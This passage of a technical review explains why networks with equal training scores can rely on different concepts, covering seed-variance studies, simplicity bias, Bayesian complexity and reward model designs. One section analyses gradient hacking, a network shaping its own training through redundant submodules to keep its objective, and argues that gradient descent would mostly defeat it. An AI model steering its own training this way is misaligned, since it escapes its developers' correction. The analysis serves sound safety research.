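Kumar and colleagues next varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the Picbreeder network, one weight opens and closes the skull's mouth, another makes it wink, and most changes leave the picture looking like a skull. In the trained network, changing a weight usually distorts the picture and breaks its symmetry. They found the same contrast with a butterfly and an apple. One weight in the Picbreeder apple network swings the stem from side to side, while weights that change the size of the trained network's apple also disturb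 its stem.

Kumar and colleagues tested whether the trained network contained the same tidy structure spread across combinations of units. Re-plotting the hidden layers along their main directions of variation made them only slightly more orderly. Changing weights in random combinations, rather than one at a time, did not remove the contrast either. Networks built from ReLUs, the standard simple unit, were also disorganised.

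*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes cases like these as representations that are equivalent on observed data but disagree under intervention. A gradient step is an intervention on the weights, so two networks that behave alike now may behave differently after further training. The skull experiment makes this likely but doesn't measure it, because varying a weight by hand shows only nearby networks, not where training on a new picture would lead. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026) find that what a simple linear network computes and how it represents its input can, in general, vary independently, but that requiring the network to tolerate random changes to its weights sharply limits the representations it can use.

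The disorder should not be blamed on gradient descent alone. The Picbreeder network came from a long series of human choices, and symmetry appeared in its ancestors well before anything resembling a skull. Kumar and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the evolutionary software evolved networks to reproduce finished Picbreeder images without human guidance. These networks had many more units and connections than the originals, so having a fixed target may matter more than the search method.

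However, *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) shows that, in a class of deep linear networks, SGD's implicit penalty on the gradient leads different networks to the same representation, up to rotation and scaling. This holds even if the networks have different architectures and see the data in different forms. The theorem doesn't cover the skull network, which is nonlinear. That network also trained on the full image at every step, so it lacked the sampling noise that usually contributes to this penalty. Even where the theorem applies, it implies only that the networks agree with each other, and they could all share the rival concept.

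### Would two agreeing submodules stay in agreement?

If two parts of a network always agree, it may seem that neither could change without spoiling the output. This idea came up in a discussion of *gradient hacking*, in which a network influences its own training to preserve its objective. The network would hold two identical copies of a submodule, and a combining function would pass on their shared output if they agreed and produce zero or nonsense if they didn't.

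*Gradient descent is not just more efficient genetic algorithms*, a September 2021 forum post by leogao, argues that this would work against random mutation but not against gradient descent. A mutation would almost always change one copy without the other, and selection would eliminate the result. Gradient descent adjusts all weights together, so it can change both copies in the same direction and keep them in agreement.

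A short proof supports the post. Let C(p, q) be the combined output when the copies output p and q, and assume C is differentiable. The copies would block the gradient only if the slopes of C in p and in q were both zero wherever p = q. The slope of C(x, x) is the sum of those two slopes, so it would also be zero, and C(x, x) would be constant. The copies' output would then have no effect whenever they agreed, so there would be no reason to protect it from the gradient.

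One commenter accepted the mathematics but denied that it describes training in practice. Real steps have a finite size, and a step that leaves the narrow region of agreement even slightly meets a steep rise in the loss. A simple loss shows the difficulty:

L = ½ × ((p + q)/2 − 1)² + (K/2) × (p − q)²

The first term is smallest when the average output is 1, and the second penalises disagreement with strength K. Gradient descent is stable here only if the learning rate is below 1/K. With K = 10,000, halving the error in the average within this limit takes at least about 14,000 steps. A learning rate ten times the limit would multiply any disagreement by 19 at each step, so a rounding difference of one part in 10¹⁶ would become as large as the outputs in about 13 steps.

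Others replied that the combining function would need some tolerance, because learned submodules would never agree exactly. This tolerance makes K smaller and the joint movement faster. The dispute is therefore partly about how strict the check is. A strict check can slow gradient descent greatly but makes the network fragile, while a tolerant one gives little protection.

Evidence on ordinary networks suggests that units that agree can keep agreeing during training. Chen and colleagues prove that if two units in the same layer have identical incoming and outgoing weights, SGD keeps them identical at any learning rate and batch size. Whether merely similar units converge depends on the balance between gradient noise and the curvature of the loss. In two trained image classifiers, Chen and colleagues found large clusters of units with nearly identical weights, and higher learning rates usually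 left fewer distinct units. However, these networks add the units' contributions together, with no combining function that penalizes disagreement.

The person who first suggested protection by redundancy objected that the post had changed the proposal. The original proposal needed no special checking function. Two different computations, such as counting an animal's legs and judging its size, could each contain a piece of logic that makes the model fail under a certain condition. Removing one piece would not prevent the failure while the other remained, so the gradient for each would be close to zero. The reply was that if changing either weight alone has no effect, changing both can't have an effect either.

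That reply holds only for very small changes. Let u and v measure how strongly the two pieces are active, from 0 to 1, and suppose the loss is 1 − (1 − u)(1 − v). At u = v = 1, both slopes are zero, so gradient descent changes neither piece, even though switching both off would lower the loss from 1 to 0. A slight weakening of both pieces is enough to change this. At u = v = 0.99, each slope is 0.01, and every step that weakens one piece increases the slope for the other. With a learning rate of 0.05, gradient descent would switch both off in about 95 steps.

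This calculation assumes that the condition occurs in the training data. If it never does, the two pieces cause no errors there, and the output error in their gradient is zero however they are arranged. They can then persist without redundancy, although weight decay may still shrink them.

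## How differently do models with equal test scores behave?

Researchers measure how differently models with equal test scores behave off-distribution by running the same training procedure many times and changing only the random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. They then compare the models on ordinary test data and on a *stress test*, an evaluation whose inputs are chosen to reveal which property a model relies on. The best-known experiments date from 2019 to 2023 and used networks far smaller than today's. Work since 2025 has extended them to newer language models.

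### Photographs, eye scans and gender

D'Amour and colleagues tested several kinds of model in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They tested the copies on ordinary ImageNet images, on damaged versions of the same images, and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The spread in the table is the standard deviation across the 50 copies.

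| Test images | Average accuracy | Spread (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 |

The copies' scores differed over 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and a copy's score on ordinary images barely predicted its score on pixelated ones.

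Pairs of copies gave different labels to 16% of ordinary images and 51% of ObjectNet images. Part of this increase arises because ObjectNet is harder, and two models that are both wrong can give different wrong labels. But the copies still agreed on 49% of ObjectNet images, although each was right on only about 26%, so they gave the same wrong label to at least 23% of them.

D'Amour and colleagues repeated the test with 30 copies of BiT, a larger classifier pretrained on 300 million images. Its average accuracy was higher on every test, but the copies still differed, with a spread of 0.1 points on ordinary images, 0.5 on ObjectNet and 1.9 on images with changed contrast.

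In a medical example, ten copies of a model that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina differed only in the random start of fine-tuning, the training that adapts a trained network to a task. Their performance varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the ordinary test. Two of the copies gave similarly reliable probabilities for the four familiar camera types but differed markedly in reliability on the new one.

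The team also studied BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They pretrained five copies on general text and fine-tuned each 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are in meaning. The 100 resulting models did about equally well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 between their judgments and human ones. To measure reliance on gender, the team checked whether a model rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a woman is walking" or to "a man is walking", and repeated this for many professions. The correlation between these results and the share of women in each profession in the United States ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across models. On another task, working out which noun a pronoun refers to, accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5%, while the correlation with employment figures ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

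### Why spread between identical runs indicates a tie

A structural conflict favours the wrong solution in every run, so runs that differ only in their random choices should show the same defects. If their ordinary test scores match but their stress-test results differ, training can reach several solutions that score equally well, and the random choices affect which one it reaches. In the BERT experiment, some models scored as well as the rest while relying only weakly on gender, so a good score did not require relying on it strongly.

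Repeated training runs can produce models that behave alike even when several concepts fit the training data equally well. In the earlier tomato calculation, every run that starts from zero weights ends up relying on redness to the same degree, so a hundred such runs would all behave the same way on a yellow tomato. Repeated runs therefore reveal a tie between concepts only when the random seed can affect which one the model relies on.

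On pixelated images, the ResNet-50 copies lost an average of more than 50 percentage points of accuracy. The 2.4-point spread measures only how much the copies differed from one another, so it doesn't explain the whole drop.

### One hundred copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the same pretrained network 100 times, varying only the starting weights of the small classifier on top and the order of the training examples. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. On ordinary test sentences, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of models gave the same answer to 93.1% of examples on average.

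In the training data, a sentence that reuses the words of another often follows from it, so a model could learn to judge by word overlap instead of the intended concept, meaning. The two concepts give different answers for pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", which share every word although neither implies the other. On such swaps, the models' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. Guessing would give 50%, so even the best model used word order only some of the time. Accuracy varied much less in five of the stress test's six main categories.

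D'Amour and colleagues later repeated the experiment with five pretrained networks, fine-tuning each one 20 times. The ordinary scores again stayed within about one point of each other. The stress-test results depended on both the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed, so some of the variation arose before fine-tuning.

Two follow-up studies looked for differences between the models that did well on word overlap and those that did badly. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, mixed the weights of two models, A and B, in varying proportions:

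θ = α × θ_A + (1 − α) × θ_B

As α goes from 0 to 1, the mixed network moves in a straight line from B to A. The loss on ordinary data stayed low along the whole line when A and B were the same kind of model, but rose in the middle when they were different kinds. The two kinds therefore occupy separate low-loss regions. A model's region predicted its stress-test result much better than the sharpness of its minimum did, a property that some earlier work had linked to poor generalisation. On a second task, recognising duplicate questions, longer training moved some models near the boundary into the better region, but models deep inside either region moved further into it.

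Juneja and colleagues found that the models that did better on word overlap tended to make a different mistake, assuming that a sentence implies every complete clause inside it, so that "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would imply that the artist slept. Neither region, then, contains models that have simply learned grammar. The two groups also differ significantly in ordinary performance, though all 100 models are within 1.2 points of each other.

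In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) took the ten best and ten worst models on the word-overlap test and joined the early layers of one model to the later layers of another. When they joined the models at an early layer, the combined network did almost as well as the originals, whichever models they used. When they joined them more than three quarters of the way through, combining a good model with a bad one reduced accuracy a lot, while combining two of the same kind barely reduced it. So the two kinds process sentences in much the same way at first and diverge near the end. They may well hold the same information and use it differently, but this experiment doesn't identify which features the last layers use.

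### How much of the spread is noise?

Scores vary by luck even among equally good models, because every test set is finite. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained the same classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The scores had a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. When Jordan split the 10,000 test images into two halves, the runs in the top quarter on one half scored only 0.02 points above average on the other, so a lucky run had almost no advantage on new images.

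The explanation is that the runs make nearly independent errors. If a share eᵢ of all runs gets image i wrong, and an error on one image says nothing about errors on the others, the variance of the score on n images is

(1/n²) × [e₁(1 − e₁) + e₂(1 − e₂) + … + eₙ(1 − eₙ)]

For CIFAR-10 this formula gives a standard deviation of 0.145 points, compared with 0.149 in the actual runs. The small excess reflects real differences between models. Jordan estimated that on an unlimited supply of similar images, the standard deviation between runs would be only 0.033 points.

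This result supports the claim that the models are tied on the training distribution, and it undermines the practice of retraining until a good test score appears. The models still differ on other data. Jordan trained 1,000 smaller ImageNet classifiers and estimated a real spread in accuracy of 0.034 points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 points, over seven times as much, on sketches of the same kinds of objects.

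The formula can also check the older results. ImageNet's test set has 50,000 images, so at an average accuracy of 19.7%, independent errors would produce a standard deviation of at most 0.18 points. The 2.4 points observed on pixelated images are 13 times that. For the BERT models, a test with only 100 subject-object swaps would have a standard deviation of at most five points, so the scores of 100 equally good models would typically span about 25 points, compared with the 66 observed.

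Other results are less secure. The spread of 0.2 points on ObjectNet is small, although in a permutation test, randomly distributed errors had only a 0.2% probability of producing so much variation. The eye study had only 287 images from the new camera, but the extra spread was still statistically significant after allowing for the small sample. In a similar study of ten skin-condition classifiers, accuracy seemed to vary more for two skin types than overall. Chance could easily explain one of these differences, and the evidence for the other was modest.

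Failed training can also cause spread. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases and estimated that the real spread on ordinary data was 0.21 points for the smaller version and 2.08 for the larger. Some runs of the larger version were simply worse. The gender results also came from the larger version, but failed training is unlikely to explain them because those models all scored about equally well on the ordinary test.

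The large spreads on pixelated images and word overlap therefore hold up, and the spread in reliance on gender probably does too. Researchers need to check small differences on small stress tests against noise before treating them as a sign of different concepts.

### Two rules that fit the same examples

Some recent experiments deliberately use training data that two different rules fit equally well. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to classify strings of brackets. Every training string either had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was properly nested, or had neither property, so counting the brackets and checking the nesting gave the same labels. All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on ordinary strings.

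The stress test used strings with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in the wrong order, such as "())(". One group of networks accepted almost all of them, as the counting rule requires, and another rejected most of them, as the nesting rule requires. Networks with one layer never learned the nesting rule. For networks with two or three layers, whether they learned it depended on the training settings and the seed.

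A third, smaller group accepted a string if it began with an opening bracket. This is surprising because, unlike the others, this rule mislabels half of the negative training examples, so these networks can't have relied on it alone for ordinary strings. Li and colleagues suggest that the networks learned the rule early in training and later learned to suppress it on ordinary strings but not elsewhere. If so, a list of all the rules that fit the training data could omit the one a network follows on new inputs.

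In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found a similar split in grammar. They trained small language models to turn statements into questions, using 80 seeds for each setting. Every training question fitted both a rule that moves the first auxiliary verb to the front and a rule that moves the main clause's auxiliary there. For "The dog that can swim will bark", the main-clause rule gives "Will the dog that can swim bark?", while the first-auxiliary rule gives "Can the dog that swim will bark?"

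The training data also contained ordinary statements, some of which indirectly encouraged one rule or the other. When 90% of these favoured the main-clause rule, most six-layer models scored 100% on the stress test and some scored 0%. Three-layer models mostly scored around 70%, because they applied neither rule consistently. Adding layers made each model more consistent, but different runs still learned different rules. Some runs learned the other rule even when all the statements favoured the main-clause rule.

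Zhao and colleagues also took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a pretrained model with half a billion parameters, randomly reset its last layer 80 times and continued training on news text and multiple-choice questions. When multiple-choice questions made up 10% of the data, some runs scored close to zero on a multiple-choice test, while others scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. The training losses did not split into two groups this way. But the low-scoring runs had failed to learn the answer format, so this is evidence about acquiring a skill, not about two concepts that fit the training data equally well. A model three times as large learned the format in every run.

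### Repeated pretraining runs

Repeating the full pretraining of a language model is expensive, so most of the direct evidence comes from small models. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) assembled ten training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy on standard tests was largely stable across random seeds. The only two outliers were runs of the largest model in which the loss suddenly jumped during training.

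Individual answers were less stable. Agreement between runs, measured by Cohen's kappa, was about 0.5, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. On questions with four equally common answers, two runs with this kappa choose the same answer about 62% of the time. Small models guess on many questions, so the disagreement need not reflect different concepts, but runs with similar accuracy can still answer many questions differently.

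*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares the next-word probabilities from five of the runs at each size. Early in training, the runs became more alike as they learned how common each word is. They then moved apart as they began to use context, even though every run was getting better at prediction. Later, the larger models slowly converged again, but the smallest models ended about as far apart as they had started. On rare words, the runs differed more at the end of training than at the beginning, as one would expect if the data constrain a model least where there are the fewest examples.

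Results for larger models appear to conflict. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that benchmark accuracy varied greatly across eight runs of models with 1.3 billion parameters, and still varied substantially when only the starting weights changed. By contrast, *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) gives average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for three runs of a model with 3 billion parameters. The same three runs were 1.6 points apart on a separate grammar test.

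Averaging explains part of the difference, since a run that does worse on one task may do better on another. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), three versions of a model with 1.6 billion parameters had average scores between 55.5 and 55.7, while their scores on a test of common sense ranged from 63.1 to 64.8. These versions shared the first 90% of their training, so complete reruns would probably differ more.

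In fine-tuning, the spread across random seeds can also differ widely between tasks. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) found standard deviations across five seeds of about 4.3 points on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and 0.3 points on recognising duplicate questions. Jordan's warning applies here too, because small test sets produce large swings by chance.

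Van der Wal and colleagues list earlier collections of repeated training runs. The largest models in those collections are ten models with 7 billion parameters, which Madaan and colleagues trained in 2024. The largest current models have hundreds of times as many parameters, and stable averages at smaller sizes are weak evidence about how such models would differ from one another on a particular stress test.

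### Equal pretraining loss, different abilities

Researchers can also look for hidden differences by changing the training method while keeping the final loss the same. *Nexus* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared AdamW with a variant that favours solutions where the gradients from different data sources point in similar directions, keeping the data, network and other settings the same. The table gives results for a model with 3 billion parameters.

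| Measure | AdamW | Nexus |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | 1.606 | 1.602 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 44% | 59% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH) | 32% | 40% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 43% | 47% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 47.8% | 48.9% |
| Mixed reasoning (BBH) | 36.6% | 36.6% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 32.8% | 29.6% |

The two losses differed by 0.004, while the scores in school mathematics differed by 15 points. With 1 billion parameters, the two losses were equal to three decimal places, and the average score rose by only 1.7 points. The main comparison does not include the spread across seeds, so some of the smaller differences may be noise. For the larger model, the loss on the tests' answers, a smoother measure than accuracy, improved on all eight tests, including the science test on which accuracy fell.

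*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) also finds that models with similar pretraining loss sometimes performed differently after fine-tuning. Lower loss usually went with better results, but in some cases the model with the lower loss did worse. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) compares two designs for very deep networks and finds that the one with slightly lower training loss did worse on later tests.

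*LLMs on the Line* (2025), by contrast, finds that the pretraining data largely determine how a model's training loss relates to its loss on other tasks, while the architecture has little effect. Llama and Mamba models, which process text in very different ways, performed similarly after training on the same data. This finding is consistent with the other results if pretraining loss predicts average performance well and particular abilities less well. It also suggests that changing the architecture alone may do little to change how a model generalises.

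These comparisons show that pretraining loss does not determine some important behaviour in models with billions of parameters. But they all measure ability, and a model can be better at mathematics without relying on a different concept. The evidence that the random seed can determine which of two specific rules a model learns still comes mainly from small models and deliberately ambiguous data.

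## What decides between concepts that fit equally well?

When two concepts give the same training loss, the network's *inductive bias* determines which one it relies on. That bias can come from the architecture, the starting weights, the optimiser or any added penalties. In the linear tomato example, it favoured the concept with the stronger signal. In experiments, larger networks similarly tend to rely on features that are simple or easy to extract.

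### Simple features

A network that separates photographs of white swans from photographs of bears could use colour, which fails only on polar bears, or shape, which almost never fails but takes more computation. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets to test which kind of feature networks rely on.

They measure a feature's simplicity by the boundary it needs. Each input in their main datasets is a list of numbers. A simple feature needs only one cut-off, because positive numbers belong to one class and negative numbers to the other. For a complex feature, the classes alternate in five bands along the number line, so separating them takes four cut-offs. Both kinds of feature predict the label perfectly.

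Shah and colleagues trained a network with a hidden layer of 2,000 units on data with one simple feature and 249 complex ones. They then shuffled a feature's values among the test examples, which removes any link between that feature and the label. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the network to guessing, but shuffling all 249 complex features at once had no effect on how well it separated the classes.

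When Shah and colleagues removed the simple feature, networks learned the complex features from the same number of examples and reached 100% accuracy, so the complex features were not too hard to learn.

Image classifiers behaved the same way in a test where each picture showed a handwritten digit above a photograph of a vehicle, always a zero above a car or a one above a truck. Four standard classifiers relied entirely on the digit, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when it had to use the vehicle alone.

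The networks relied on the simple feature even when it was the worse predictor. In another dataset, the simple feature could classify only 95% of examples correctly, while each complex feature could classify all of them. The trained networks got about 95% of new examples right, and a search over learning rates, batch sizes, momentum and weight decay did not change this.

The two features were not tied, because a lower loss was available. But the networks got between 98% and 99.9% of their training examples right, so they had probably memorised most of the cases where the simple feature failed. That would have left little training error for the complex features to reduce. A slightly worse concept can therefore behave like a tied one if the network has enough capacity to memorise the exceptions.

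Training several networks independently and combining their answers did not help, because each one relied on the same simple feature. Shah and colleagues only conjecture that the pattern holds widely. Their datasets separate simple features from complex ones much more sharply than most real data do.

### Features that are easy to extract

Two features can need equally simple boundaries and still differ in how prominent they are in the input. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) therefore distinguishes a feature's *predictivity*, how reliably it indicates the label, from its *availability*, how easily a network can extract it. For example, an animal's texture is easy to extract from a photograph because it covers the whole body. Image classifiers often rely on texture, and might mistake a hairless cat for an elephant because of the cat's wrinkled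 skin.

Hermann and colleagues varied the two properties separately. Each example had a "core" feature that matched the label 90% of the time and a "shortcut" feature that matched it no more often than that. They mixed both into a list of 100 numbers and made the shortcut more available by multiplying its contribution, by up to 64 times in the experiments on network depth. Each feature carried some information that the other lacked, so even the best possible classifier would use both. They therefore measured how much more a network relied on the shortcut than that classifier would.

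When the features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the more available one. With enough amplification, they relied more on this shortcut even when it was less predictive. The bias was larger in deeper networks and in networks with nonlinear units, and small in purely linear networks.

The result for linear networks is consistent with the tomato calculation, in which a linear network took 90% of its output from the stronger concept. Redness and ripeness agreed on every training example, but the features in Hermann and colleagues' data disagreed on some, and those examples determine how much weight a linear network should give each feature. A nonlinear network trained on the same examples still gives the available feature too much weight.

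A feature is also less available if the network has to undo nonlinear transformations to extract it. Hermann and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks usually relied more on whichever of two equally predictive features was easier to read from the network before training. This suggests that a developer could sometimes predict which feature a network will rely on by probing it before training.

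In pictures, a feature's availability can depend simply on size. Hermann and colleagues trained an image classifier on pictures of a circle and a square, with each shape's colour carrying one of two features. The classifier relied too much on the larger shape's colour, even when that colour predicted the label less reliably than the smaller shape's. This may help explain why classifiers often rely on the background of a photograph, which usually fills more of the frame than the object.

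Many intended concepts are probably at a disadvantage because they take more computation to extract than the alternatives. For example, detecting whether an answer is correct takes far more computation than detecting whether it is long or sounds confident.

### When more data changes the choice

If a complex concept predicts better than a simple one, enough data should eventually favour it. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, estimate how much data this takes by treating learning as compression. Suppose that you want to send someone the labels for a set of photographs they already have. You could send a model that predicts the labels, followed by whatever extra information is needed to correct its predictions. The total length of the message is

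total bits = bits to describe the model + N × average bits per label

where N is the number of photographs. A learner that minimises this total accepts a more complex model only when the savings on the labels pay for it.

Three hypothetical models classify photographs of birds as land birds or water birds. The first uses only the background, which usually shows water behind a water bird. The second uses the bird's own features. The third also recognises each photographer's style and uses what that photographer tends to photograph. The models take 500, 5,000 and 50,000 bits to describe, and encoding each label then takes 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05 bits, respectively.

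| Number of photographs | Background | Bird's features | Bird and photographer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3,500 | 6,000 | 50,500 |
| 100,000 | 30,500 | 15,000 | 55,000 |
| 2,000,000 | 600,500 | 205,000 | 150,000 |

The background model has the lowest total up to 22,500 photographs, and the model of the bird's features has the lowest from there to 900,000. Above 900,000, the third model has the lowest total, although it may fail on pictures by new photographers. More data can therefore remove a trivial shortcut and later introduce a complicated cue that is unreliable elsewhere. Marty and colleagues conclude that limiting the amount of data can sometimes protect a model from such cues.

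Neither switch happens in an exact tie. If two models need the same number of bits per label, the labels add the same amount to both totals, so the simpler model has the lower total however many photographs there are.

Marty and colleagues estimate the description length of a concept by training networks on growing amounts of data in which only that concept predicts the label. They then add up how much worse the partly trained networks predict new labels than the final one does. A concept counts as simple if a network learns it from few examples, so simplicity depends on the learner as well as the concept. Pretraining can allow a network to learn even a complex concept from few examples.

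They tested the theory on coloured images of handwritten digits. The task was to decide whether a digit was below or above five, so the intended concept was the digit's shape. Colour was a simple but less reliable alternative. The complex alternative was a watermark in the last column of pixels, which a network could use only by memorising a bank of random patterns.

With little data, networks relied on colour, and with more they switched to shape. In the watermark experiments, they relied most on shape at intermediate amounts of data, then switched to the watermark with more data. A larger bank of patterns delayed that switch, as the theory predicts. Across all variations, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976.

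The theory predicts a sudden switch, but the networks shifted gradually. The theory assumes that each candidate model uses a separate set of features, while a real network can combine some features from each set. The close match comes from one small task in which the researchers knew all the candidate concepts in advance, and in most real training runs nobody knows them all.

### A formula for the trade-off

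Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe a related trade-off from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for models such as neural networks. It concerns Bayesian inference, which here means applying Bayes' rule to every possible setting of the parameters. For a large number of examples n, each solution, together with the parameter settings close to it, has a cost of approximately

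cost = n × loss + λ × log n

The logarithm is natural, and the solution with the lower cost is more probable. If one solution's cost is 5 lower, the odds in its favour are about e⁵, or 150 to one.

The *local learning coefficient*, λ, measures a solution's complexity by how precisely its parameters have to be set. With n examples, only settings whose loss is within roughly 1/n of the minimum remain plausible, and λ describes how quickly this set shrinks as n grows. In the simplest case, λ is half the number of parameters that need precise values, so parameters that can vary freely add nothing. A solution that works across a broad region of settings therefore has a low λ, even in a very large network.

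Suppose that the intended solution has a loss one millionth lower than its rival's, and that there are a billion training examples. The first term then favours the intended solution by

1,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 1,000

The logarithm of a billion is about 20.7, so each extra unit of λ offsets 20.7 of the intended solution's advantage. An advantage of 1,000 outweighs a difference in λ of up to about 48 (1,000/20.7), which in the simplest case corresponds to 96 additional parameters with precise values. If the intended solution's λ were higher by 100, the rival would remain more probable until there were about 2.15 billion examples.

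In a tie, the first terms are equal and the lower λ wins, whether or not it belongs to the intended solution. Apart from smaller terms that the formula leaves out, the odds in favour of the simpler solution are

odds = n^(difference in λ)

If the difference is 1, the odds are 1,000 to one after 1,000 examples and a billion to one after a billion. More data from the same distribution therefore strengthens the preference, so if the rival is simpler, the intended solution becomes less probable.

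The formula describes Bayesian inference, not gradient descent. Gradient descent follows a single path from its starting weights and, as the tomato example showed, can stay at the first solution it finds that fits the data, even if another is more probable.

There is some evidence that the formula is still a useful guide. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment by Carroll and colleagues on small transformers that learned to solve regression problems from examples in their input. During training, the networks first approached a general solution with a low estimated λ and later moved to a more complex one that memorised the training problems. The theory predicts the same order as n increases. But treating training steps as additional examples is an analogy, and it doesn't justify applying odds of a billion to one to a real training run.

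### The optimiser

One way to test whether the data alone determines the choice is to change the training method. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares ordinary SGD with Adam, a widely used optimiser. Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradients, so a weight with small gradients can move about as fast as one with large gradients.

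The tomato calculation shows why this could matter. Redness was three times as strong as ripeness and its weight grew three times as fast, so it supplied 90% of the output. If both weights instead moved by the same amount at each step, as they do on Adam's first step, both would end at 0.25 and redness would supply 75%. The output for a ripe yellow tomato would rise from −0.8 to −0.5, which is closer to the right answer but still wrong.

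Vasudeva and colleagues found a similar effect in a task where two concepts fit the training data almost equally well. They put a small red patch in the corner of every image of a handwritten 0 and a green patch in the corner of every image of a 1 or 2. The network could learn either the digits or the colours. On test images with the patch colours swapped, the network trained with Adam got 86% right, compared with 66.6% for the one trained with SGD.

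They also used the pictures that combine digits with vehicles, but this time the digit matched the label only 95% of the time, while the vehicle always matched it. They grouped the test pictures by the class each half indicated. Accuracy in the worst group was 0.8% with SGD and 14% with Adam. When they retrained only the last layer on balanced data, these figures rose to 71% and 85%. The network trained with SGD had therefore learned a lot about the vehicles, even though it made almost no use of that information.

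Adam also gave better results for the worst-performing group on four standard datasets of photographs and text. Vasudeva and colleagues prove that, in a simple kind of two-layer network, gradient descent uses only one of two informative features, while a simplified version of Adam uses both. A bias towards simple features can improve results on ordinary test data, so they don't conclude that Adam is always preferable.

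### Two reward models from the same data

The form of a network's output can matter just as much. A *reward model* scores a language model's responses, often to provide the reward for further training. It is trained on pairs of responses, one marked as better, and its loss falls as it scores that response higher relative to the other. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compare two common designs that can start from the same language model and use the same data and loss.

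An *explicit* reward model takes the network's internal values after it has read the prompt and the response, and computes the score as a weighted sum of them. An *implicit* reward model uses the probability that the language model gives to the response:

score = β × log(probability now / probability before training)

Here β is a fixed number. A response scores well if training has made it more probable.

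In a controlled experiment, Razin and colleagues used prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. They wrote four responses that agreed, which they marked as better, and four that disagreed. The explicit and implicit models both learned to rank these responses perfectly, including on new prompts. When the researchers reworded the responses without changing their meaning, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models got only about 2% right.

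Guessing would have given 50%, so the implicit models had learned something that systematically reversed the ranking. Razin and colleagues trace this to how a gradient step changes the scores. In an explicit model, raising the score of one response also raises the scores of responses with similar internal values, which often means similar meanings. In an implicit model, the effect depends on the exact words. The probabilities of all possible next words add to one, so making "yes" more probable can make "certainly" less probable in the same position, and making "no" less probable can raise the score of "never".

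Razin and colleagues also tested an alternative explanation, that implicit models do worse because they have to learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. They trained both designs to recognise routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start, which are hard to find but easy to check. The implicit models recognised 99.3% of these routes on new examples but could not produce any.

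The designs also differed on more realistic data. The table shows average accuracy for six language models with between one and eight billion parameters.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same kind | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same kind | 97.1% | 97.2% |
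| Mathematics | Mathematics in a different style | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

After training on mathematics, the explicit and implicit designs did equally well on the ordinary test, but the explicit design did 47 points better on mathematical answers in a different style. A developer who ran only the ordinary test would have had no reason to prefer either design. After training on chat, however, the explicit design did worse than the implicit one on mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues leave the reason for future work.

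### Is the intended concept usually the simpler one?

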